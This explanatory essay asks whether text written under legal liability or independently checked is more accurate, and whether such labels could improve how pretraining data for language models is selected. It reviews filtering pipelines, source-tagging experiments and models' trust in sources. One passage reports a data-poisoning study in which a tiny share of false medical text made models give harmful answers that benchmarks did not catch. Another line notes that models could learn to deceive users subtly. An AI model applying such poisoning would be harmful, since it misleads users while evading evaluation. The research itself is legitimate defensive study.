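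Another test comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect their countries' audit firms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients managed earnings less. The PCAOB can also fine auditors and decide who may audit listed companies, so inspection probably increased both the chance of detection and the penalty.

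In Becker's model, penalties and checks strengthen each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the effect. If the chance of detection is 1%, doubling a $5 million penalty adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of a lie. If the chance is 30%, it adds $1.5 million. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, fits the model. Higher wages, which give officials more to lose if caught, reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

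A third possibility is that careful people and companies write the regulated documents. This could explain part of the difference between SPAC companies and companies that held a traditional IPO, and between listed and private drug companies. It can't explain why the same Gujarat audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, why Danish employees changed only the income that nobody else had reported, or why SPAC companies stopped publishing long forecasts once their mergers were complete. Still, who files can affect the average accuracy of a kind of document, because those with the most to hide, such as Gujarat's dirtiest plants, may avoid filing.

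Verification has the strongest support of the three explanations. Both large field experiments changed the chance of a check, and a check before publication can correct an error even when there is no penalty. Liability comes second. Evidence from American courts suggests it has some effect of its own, but the studies disagree about its size. The law also leads to more verification, which these comparisons miss, since many companies would never have registered a drug trial or hired an auditor without a legal duty to do so. Differences between authors come third in the seven cases, because many of the results hold when the author stays the same.

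That last ranking may not hold between very different kinds of text, such as annual reports and social media posts, whose authors differ much more.

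## How training data is selected now, and whether models learn which sources to trust

Developers train language models on text that includes both annual reports and social media posts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens, mostly from web archives such as Common Crawl. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use automatic filters to decide which pages to keep.

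### How developers filter the web

Developers usually start with simple rules, which might drop a page because it is very short, contains a banned word or consists mostly of computer code.

Developers also remove duplicates. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), the most common method turns short runs of words from each page into a fingerprint, which lets a computer find near-copies quickly. A press release copied by a thousand sites then appears in the training data only once or a few times. Most posts survive if a thousand people repeat a rumor in their own words, although some newer pipelines also look for pages with the same meaning.

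Finally, developers score the remaining pages with a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to sort pages into better and worse. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained one to distinguish reference text, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, and favored pages that resembled the reference text. Developers now often have a large language model grade a sample of pages, for example on how educational they are, and then train a smaller classifier to predict the grades.

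*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an open pipeline of this kind. After removing duplicates, the developers use one classifier to sort pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. A second classifier gives each page a quality score. Within each topic, the developers rank the pages by score and divide them into 20 equal tiers, which makes 480 groups. A politics page reaches the top tier if it scores higher than 95% of other politics pages, even if most science pages score higher.

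This produces a pool of 8 trillion tokens. The developers then filter it by quality and adjust the share of each topic to get the final mixture. Both classifiers use fastText, a fast method that works from the words and short phrases on a page and doesn't look anything up. A page with the wrong year for a treaty would get almost the same score as one with the right year.

Filters also discard good pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that standard rules, at their usual settings, removed a lot of high-quality technical text. The model's developers now separate technical pages early and don't apply a classifier to mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) traced useful factual pages that appeared among the top five search results. Of these, 41% were missing from the raw collection. The filters discarded another 24%, about two in five of the useful pages they received,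 and only 35% made it into the training data.

A small classifier had caused part of the problem by rejecting valuable pages. A larger one ranked pages better, but running it on every page would have taken more than 200,000 hours of graphics processor time. The developers instead used a cascade of classifiers, which kept about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the computation.

### Whether high-scoring pages are accurate

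Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether GPT-3's filter favors news from factually reliable outlets. They rebuilt the filter from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from outlets with a good record on facts and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With more than 17,000 articles, the test would probably have detected any sizable difference. The ratings applied to whole outlets, though, so some articles from the unreliable ones were presumably accurate.

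Topic and style strongly affected the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. The filter also gave higher scores to newspapers from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas.

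Some newer filters do take accuracy into account. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, developers had a language model grade 250,000 web pages in each language on criteria that included "factual reliability and use of credible sources". They then trained a classifier on the overall grades. It scored about 75% on F1, a standard measure of a classifier's performance, but this measures how well it matched the language model's grades, not whether the pages were accurate.

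*Edu-QuRating* (2026) gives factual accuracy its own score. Its developers kept only pages that were above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. The scorer was a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It read each page in chunks of 512 tokens. A model like this can probably recognize a page about the flat Earth but is unlikely to notice a wrong date. Even GPT-5.4 had difficulty finding the errors Iwamoto and colleagues hid in newspaper articles.

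Other widely used filters don't try to measure accuracy. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists no accuracy assessment for C4 or DCLM, two popular collections of web text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) applied ten classifiers to about 3 million pages and explains that "quality" means a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for the trained model's benchmark scores. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a page is true. Repeating Gururangan and colleagues' comparison with a current filter would take few resources and would show whether this has changed.

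### Random tags that mark reliable text

Filtering matters less if a model can learn on its own which text to rely on. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with invented sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further on questions about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".

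The training text also included definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second were always wrong. For example, if a definition with the first tag defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

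In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, half with each tag, without any questions or answers. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When they asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

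One result doesn't fit. The researchers also defined some aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, but the reliable tag did have an advantage when they combined the two stages into one.

In another version of the experiment, each tag was right only some of the time. When the first tag was usually reliable, the model absorbed the occasional false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the second tag. A model can therefore be more likely to absorb a source's rare errors when that source is usually right.

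"Reliable" here also means consistent with the rest of the training text. If most of that text repeated a myth, a source that repeated it too would look reliable.

### Web addresses as source tags

Web pages already have a possible source tag, the address of the site. In a simplified version of this setup, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed invented biographies with unrelated text and found that a model memorized more of the biographies if each began with a special token. They argued that the token helped the model recognize a source rich in knowledge, as a web address might.

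In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the real name of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work on text without a tag. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters. TruthfulQA is a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception.

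| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Standard, with extra quality filtering | 160 billion | 56.0% | 37.8% |
| Standard, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| Source tags, then none | 160 billion | 56.7% | 38.5% |

With tags, the model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. It also scored 3.3 points higher on TruthfulQA than the standard model trained on the same amount of text. The test has at most 1,000 questions and the researchers trained each model only once, so that difference could partly be luck. More text or stricter filtering raised the TruthfulQA score nearly as much.

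Gao and colleagues then replaced every site name, such as Wikipedia, with a meaningless code, and the average stayed at 56.7%. The labels therefore only had to show which pages came from the same site. Labels that described a page's topic worked almost as well. The model may have learned to give more weight to useful groups of pages, but Gao and colleagues suggest that it could also have learned a better organized representation of the web without learning which groups were of higher quality.

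Putting a site name before a question also changed the trained model's answers. On one test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% without a site name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Made-up names, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped. The name seems to affect what kind of text the model imitates, and anyone could choose an impressive name.

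Joshi and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024. They suggested that models learn "personas", groups of writers with similar habits, and that a model is more truthful when it imitates a truthful persona.

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed labels for quality and subject needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Broad categories made no noticeable difference, which suggests that simply labeling text as written under liability or not may not help.

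### Source labels in a prompt

Most models learn from text that isn't labeled with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models had trouble discounting untrustworthy sources in a prompt, and suggested this may be because they had to learn about sources mainly from writing style.

Models can distinguish credible sources from less credible ones to some extent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from made-up sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but the preference could reverse when a less credible source repeated its claim.

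Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't work well either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer, and stated how often that predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, and the answer from one that is never right must be wrong. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

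*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested whether labels on a search tool's results changed how often six models adopted those results. Labels that named a source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, reduced adoption only modestly on average. A "Low" reliability label had the largest average effect and reduced adoption in all six models, but adoption remained high.

These experiments test how models interpret prompts, not how they learn in pretraining. They suggest that labeling documents would achieve little unless the model had also learned to use the labels.

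### When false text does harm

A model may be able to ignore some false text without labels, because errors are often inconsistent with each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others they all followed the same false rule.

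Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)]

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Many earlier studies compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. If a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, but the model is right only half the time.

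The largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one false rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions happened to be shorter. Smaller models did not favor the correct solutions in either case.

In another test, with models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the wrong solutions were random in one dataset and followed a pattern the model could learn in another. The share for the correct solutions fell from about 55% with the random errors to about 43% with the pattern. With one false rule of a different kind, however, the share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov doesn't know why.

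Models trained on arithmetic may not behave like models trained on the web. But if the result holds more widely, misprints do less damage than a consistent myth or a mistake that a whole profession shares, such as the FBI hair examiners' exaggerations. Quality filters probably add to the damage if they remove careless pages and keep well-written ones that repeat the same error.

A small amount of consistent misinformation may be enough to make a model less reliable. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a common training collection with false medical text. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that would be 1 million, or about 2,000 short articles. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but they did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original data, so a developer who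 judged the data by those scores would not have noticed the problem.

### Scoring sites by their facts

Developers could check what a page claims instead of judging it by its style or publisher. Srba and colleagues distinguish these approaches in fake news research, where "knowledge-based" methods compare claims with reliable sources.

Dong and other researchers at Google tried a large-scale version in 2015, which they called Knowledge-Based Trust. Their software extracted simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality, and rated each source by how many of its facts seemed correct. A wrong fact might be the site's mistake, or the software might have misread the page. The researchers therefore jointly estimated which facts were true, how accurate each source was and how often the software misread pages. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and rated 119 million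 pages.

This comes closer to measuring accuracy than a quality score does, and it would treat a careful amateur site fairly. But it covers only claims that software can reduce to a simple fact. It would not flag pages that are true but one-sided, such as the many posts about medical tests that mentioned benefits and no harms. An error can also look true when several sources copy it.

### Separating what people say from what is true

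Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the nonprofit LawZero propose a more radical change, a system that would never treat an ordinary sentence from the web as a fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, whose main aim is to be an AI without goals of its own.

Before training, software would sort all the data into two kinds of record. *Factual observations* are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Everything else is a *communication act*, which records only who said what, where and when. For example, a record could truthfully state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, even though that claim is false.

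The model would then have to explain why people said what they did. For every claim *x*, it must consider "*x* is true" as one possible explanation and estimate its probability. In principle, it would use Bayes' rule:

P(*x* | claim) = P(claim | *x*) P(*x*) / [P(claim | *x*) P(*x*) + P(claim | not *x*) P(not *x*)]

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before it is published. If a website would publish it 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, publication raises the probability to 75%. If the website sells a product and would publish the claim 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 50%. If a careful source would publish it 90% of the time when it is true but only 1% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to about 99%.

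Users could then ask whether *x* is true, as well as what people would say about it. An ordinary language model learns only to continue text, which mixes the two questions.

One objection is that factual observations are rare outside science and mathematics, so the model might learn to predict what people say about history or politics without learning to judge whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the model gets practice in every subject by considering "*x* is true" as an explanation for each claim. They also assume that the model will usually favor true explanations, because one fact can account for many separate statements, but they say experiments must test this assumption.

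Krestnikov's results are a reason to doubt it, because a single false rule can also account for many statements, and his models mostly didn't favor the truth over such a rule. But those models had no records marked as direct observations, which in LawZero's design could contradict an otherwise consistent false theory.

Nobody has yet shown that the design works at scale. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must do but give no algorithm for it, and they don't intend to start from an existing language model. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to manipulate the model, so their argument doesn't cover a deliberate attack like the one Alber and colleagues simulated.

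In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same idea, Bengio classifies even the claims in a scientific paper as communication acts. A company's annual report would presumably be classified the same way, and the model would have to infer from other evidence how reliable its audited figures are.

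## Liability as a label for choosing training data

Under LawZero's design, a model would infer how reliable an annual report is. A developer could instead decide this in advance by labeling all text written under legal liability.

Beier's *Superharddata* (2026) proposes a label of this kind. Beier sorts information by "the liability pressure under which it was generated" and objects that developers now treat a Reddit comment about nuclear physics much like a peer-reviewed safety audit. An earlier version, *The Liability-Grounded Neuro-Symbolic Bridge* (2025), compares legal liability to a loss function, the score a model is trained to reduce. On this view, the threat of a lawsuit pushes authors away from false statements much as the score pushes a model away from bad predictions. Both versions offer a theory and a plan for producing more text under liability, but no experiment.

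The strictest way to use the label is to train only on the marked documents. A developer could also train on everything but show the model the marked documents several times. The mildest option is to leave the mixture unchanged and add a source tag to the marked documents.

### The closest experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these options makes a model more accurate. Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, came closest. They collected documents that companies filed with the SEC from 1996 to 2023, and argued that this text is probably more factual than web pages because companies face penalties for false filings. They then continued training two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, each on a billion tokens from the filings.

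| Test | Pythia before | Pythia after | Phi before | Phi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in financial contracts (F1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Judging the tone of financial news (F1) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Toxic replies | 5.8% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 11.3% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.0% | 26.7% | 27.3% | 24.8% |

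None of these tests measures whether the models became more truthful. MMLU-Pro comes closest because it requires knowledge, and Phi-1.5 lost about a quarter of its score on that test. Guessing would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro and 25% on GPQA, so Pythia's results on both are weak evidence. Chicago Booth's article about the research, *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, credits the dataset with "higher accuracy", but this refers to the two financial tasks.

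Wang and Levy also compared the new models only with the originals. They did not train a third pair on a billion tokens of ordinary business text, so the financial gains could come from the subject matter rather than from liability. They trained each model once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

### How much text there is

*EDGAR-CORPUS* (Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) contains only annual reports, while Wang and Levy included nearly every kind of company filing. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) added patents, court documents and government publications to give developers text they could use without breaking copyright or contract law. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) gathered legal and administrative text in *Pile of Law* to study how developers should filter out private or offensive material. The largest mixed collection, *The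 Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), combines 30 sources that are openly licensed or in the public domain.

| Collection | Relevant contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EDGAR-CORPUS | Annual reports of 38,009 companies, 1993–2020 | 6.5 billion tokens |
| BeanCounter | Company filings of most kinds | 159 billion tokens, or 111 billion without near-duplicates |
| KL3M | Company filings | 975 billion tokens |
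| KL3M | Patents | 82 billion tokens |
| KL3M | Documents from federal court cases | 71 billion tokens |
| Pile of Law | Court opinions and filings, contracts, statutes and more | About 256 gigabytes |
| Common Pile, after filtering | Patents | 661 gigabytes |
| Common Pile, after filtering | Court opinions | 77 gigabytes or more |

The KL3M figure for company filings is much larger than BeanCounter's, presumably in part because Wang and Levy left standard forms and tables of numbers out of BeanCounter. Chicago Booth puts deduplicated Common Crawl at just under 15 trillion tokens. BeanCounter would add less than 1% to that, and all of KL3M would add about 9%.

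Some of this text isn't written under liability. A statute doesn't report facts, a contract mostly records promises, and nobody can sue a judge for getting a fact wrong in an opinion. Even in BeanCounter, 29% of the tokens come from attachments, such as a credit agreement about as long as the annual report it accompanies.

The collections also leave out many of the audited figures, which are some of the most carefully checked material. Loukas and colleagues removed every table from the annual reports, and Wang and Levy removed the numeric ones, but the unaudited prose around the tables remains.

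To test how useful individual sources are for general training, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the larger sources and scored it on tests of knowledge and common sense. They used the scores to decide how often each source should appear in the final mixture. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text, but they used only a quarter of the patents, which reduced their share to 4%. They used court opinions once, and repeated Stack Exchange (a group of websites where anyone can answer questions), Wikipedia and Wikipedia's sister sites six times.

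They also compared whole datasets. Of the seven models, the one trained on KL3M had the lowest average score (36.2%), and the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, had the highest (43.7%). These scores don't measure truthfulness, and a dataset could make a model worse at common sense but more accurate about what it does know. Still, a developer who kept only text under liability should expect a less capable model.

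### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 claims. Of these, 100 come from text written under legal liability, and 3% of them are wrong. The other 900 come from ordinary text, and 10% of them are wrong. The full set then contains 3 + 90 = 93 errors, an error rate of 9.3%.

More generally, let *s* be the share of claims from text under liability, *a* their error rate, *b* the error rate of ordinary text, and *r* the number of times the developer repeats the first group. The error rate the model meets in training is

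E = [*r s a* + (1 − *s*) *b*] / [*r s* + (1 − *s*)]

Repeating the first group five times gives 15 + 90 = 105 errors in 1,400 claims, or 7.5%. But the first group's 3% rate counts only the errors people found. If they find one error in three, the share Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the true rate is 9%, and most of the gain disappears.

| What the developer does | Different claims left | Errors if the first group's rate is 3% | Errors if it is 9% |
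|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything once | 1,000 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Keeps only text under liability | 100 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Repeats text under liability five times | 1,000 | 7.5% | 9.6% |

The last column assumes that 10% is the true error rate for ordinary text. If people also find only a third of the errors there, the true rates are 9% for text written under liability and 30% for ordinary text, and the label is as useful as it first looked. Its usefulness depends on whether errors are harder to find in one kind of text than in the other, which nobody has measured.

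Repetition also leaves all 93 false claims in place and shows the model three of them five times. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the developer would have to repeat the first group more than 22 times. Kandpal and colleagues aimed for no more than six repetitions in their main training run, and warned that the 16 passes over some sources in a longer run may have brought diminishing returns.

If BeanCounter is a fair guide, text written under liability also makes up less than one claim in ten. If it made up 1% of all claims, repeating it six times would lower the error rate only from 9.9% to 9.6%. A tag wouldn't change these rates, so it would help only if the model learned to use it. Models did so to a small extent in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

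### Where the label goes wrong

Text written under legal liability covers few subjects. Banks and other financial firms contribute the most text to BeanCounter, and four types of filing supply 43.7% of its tokens. A model can't learn much about cooking or medieval history from these filings. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, KL3M fell furthest behind FineWeb on HellaSwag (29.9% against 48.2%), a test of common sense where training on blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies helps.

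Many of the words on those subjects are warnings. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports that the longest narrative section of an annual report is the risk factors section, where the company lists what could go wrong. In a recent year of filings, it averaged 116,779 characters, or roughly 19,000 words. A statement that sales may fall is almost impossible to get wrong, so it lowers the error rate but adds little information to the training data.

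The law may even discourage the factual statements a developer would most want. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, used a language model to separate fact from opinion in 17,276 annual reports. Companies that put more facts into their risk factors were more likely to be sued, although their share prices also did unusually well in the following weeks. Some of these companies may have added facts because they were already in trouble, which would attract lawsuits anyway. But if the threat of a lawsuit makes companies write more vaguely, a model trained on their reports could learn to do the same.

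Other filings are boastful. In a 2014 filing that Wang and Levy reproduce, the drug company Progenics quotes its chief executive on the "extraordinary progress" of its main product. This sales talk would get the same label as an audited figure. Wang and Levy warn that a filing can obey the rules and still be "subtly misleading", and that a model trained on such text might deceive its users in ways that are hard to detect.

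In a lawsuit, the label would cover both the complaint and the answer, even where they contradict each other and defamation law protects both. It would also cover the 17 million patent documents in the filtered Common Pile, some of which describe experiments that nobody has done. Given enough patents, a model might learn that the present tense signals a prediction, but a filter that used only the label would treat predicted experiments the same as completed ones.

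Old errors are another problem, because a corrected filing doesn't erase the original. Removing near-duplicates can make this worse. When Wang and Levy found a group of documents that were about 80% alike, they kept only the one filed first. If a company refiled a document to correct one false paragraph, this rule could delete the correction and keep the mistake. A developer could avoid this by keeping the latest version instead.

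Wang and Levy moved filings from companies with known frauds into a separate file of 0.3 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the cleaned text. If investigators miss two frauds in three, most fraudulent filings are still in the main collection.

If the label became valuable, people would also try to imitate the text that earns it. A classifier that recognized company filings by their style would select any website that copied that style. Kandpal and colleagues faced a similar problem with copyright, "license laundering," in which people repost someone else's work under a false open license. They excluded sources whose licensing information they couldn't trust. For web pages, they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537.

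For the same reason, a developer should take filings directly from the SEC or a court and ignore how official a page looks. This would exclude fake filings but not real ones made to influence a model. Anyone can put a story into a complaint, and a company can attach a flattering press release to a real filing.

### The best case for the label

The label takes little work to assign, because a developer can base it on a document's source instead of having a classifier score every page. Outsiders can also check the label, since the SEC's database is public.

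Text written under legal liability would be difficult to forge on a large scale. One person can publish a million web pages in a day, but a million annual reports would need a million registered companies with executives willing to sign. Complaints and patent applications are easier to produce, so this argument is strongest for company filings.

Wang and Levy found that less than 0.1% of BeanCounter appears in the web collection C4, so the filings would add new material. Each filing is also timestamped to the second. The timestamps could help a model learn that a company's 2015 revenue is not its revenue today, and help a developer match a correction to the document it corrects.

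Most current filters select very little for accuracy, so even a weak signal of it could be useful. Bommarito and colleagues write that government documents offer "higher factual reliability than many web-scraped alternatives", although they didn't measure this. The case for using the label is strongest when sources disagree about a specific fact. If a blog and an annual report give different figures for a company's revenue, the annual report is more likely to be right. But its reliability on revenue gives a developer little reason to prefer its forecasts to a careful amateur's page about birds.

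### Labeling single claims

Tax returns and Gujarat's pollution audits suggest labeling text by whether an independent party checked its claims, instead of by liability. A developer could start by labeling sections of documents. Loukas and colleagues have already split annual reports into their 20 standard sections, so it would be easy to label the audited financial statements separately from the risk factors.

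A full version would mark individual claims, including those in ordinary text. Suppose the 1,000 claims from the worked example divide as follows.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Text under liability, checked | 50 | 1 |
| Text under liability, unchecked | 50 | 2 |
| Ordinary text, checked | 200 | 4 |
| Ordinary text, unchecked | 700 | 86 |

In this invented example, a developer who kept every claim made under liability would have 100 claims, 3% of them wrong. A developer who kept every claim that had passed a check would have 250, with 2% wrong. The second developer gets more claims and a lower error rate because most of the checked claims come from ordinary text, which the first developer discards. Undetected errors would probably also do the second developer less damage, since they are more likely to survive in claims that nobody has checked.

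Labeling each claim by who checked it would take far more work. Software would have to divide each document into claims without misreading them and find out who had checked each one, which is often not on public record. Developers would also need to know who had chosen and paid the checker, because otherwise the old audits in Gujarat would count as independent checks. And a label on a single claim can't show what the author left out.

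### A fair test

A test of the liability label could start from the method of Kandpal and colleagues. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each dataset, and differences between the datasets appeared early in training. The test could use the same number of tokens, but 90% of them would be the same ordinary web text for every model, and only the remaining 2.8 billion would differ. The shared text would keep the models capable enough to answer questions, and the test would need much less text written under liability.

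Four kinds of text would separate the effect of liability from the effect of checking.

| | Independently checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Text under liability | Notes to audited accounts | Risk factors and other unaudited sections |
| Ordinary text | Articles that professional fact-checkers have reviewed | Blog posts and forum discussions |

All four kinds of text should cover the same companies and years as far as possible. If there were too little of one kind, the researchers would have to repeat every kind equally often. Filings also differ in style from blog posts, so the researchers should run the experiment again with all four kinds rewritten in the same plain style. The rewriting could introduce new errors, so they would need both versions.

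To test tags, researchers could train some models with the correct labels and others with the same labels shuffled. Gao and colleagues found that meaningless codes helped as much as real site names, so an improvement from tagging doesn't prove that a model has learned which sources to trust. The researchers should also train models of several sizes, such as 400 million, 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw an effect only in models with about 1 billion parameters or more. Several runs at each size would show how much the results vary by chance.

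After pretraining, every model would get the same brief training in answering questions and declining those it can't answer correctly. One set of test questions would cover the companies in the training text. The correct answers should come from later restatements or court findings, since a test based on the original filings would reward a model for repeating their mistakes. A second set would cover unrelated subjects, such as medicine and history. The second set matters more for Beier's proposal, which is meant to ground a model's reasoning in general.

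A model can avoid errors by saying little, so researchers should measure accuracy and also count refusals and empty answers, such as "results may vary", on questions that have a clear answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers only 40 and gets 38 right. The second is wrong in 5% of its answers and the first in 20%, but the first gives more than twice as many correct answers.

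They should also measure *calibration*, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gets six answers out of ten right but is 90% sure of each, it scores 0.33. With the same answers and 60% confidence, it scores 0.24.

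If models trained on unchecked text written under liability were more accurate than models trained on unchecked ordinary text, developers would have good reason to label training data by liability alone. If only checked texts produced more accurate models, developers should instead record which texts were checked. If the differences disappeared once all the texts had the same style, they were probably caused by how the documents were written.
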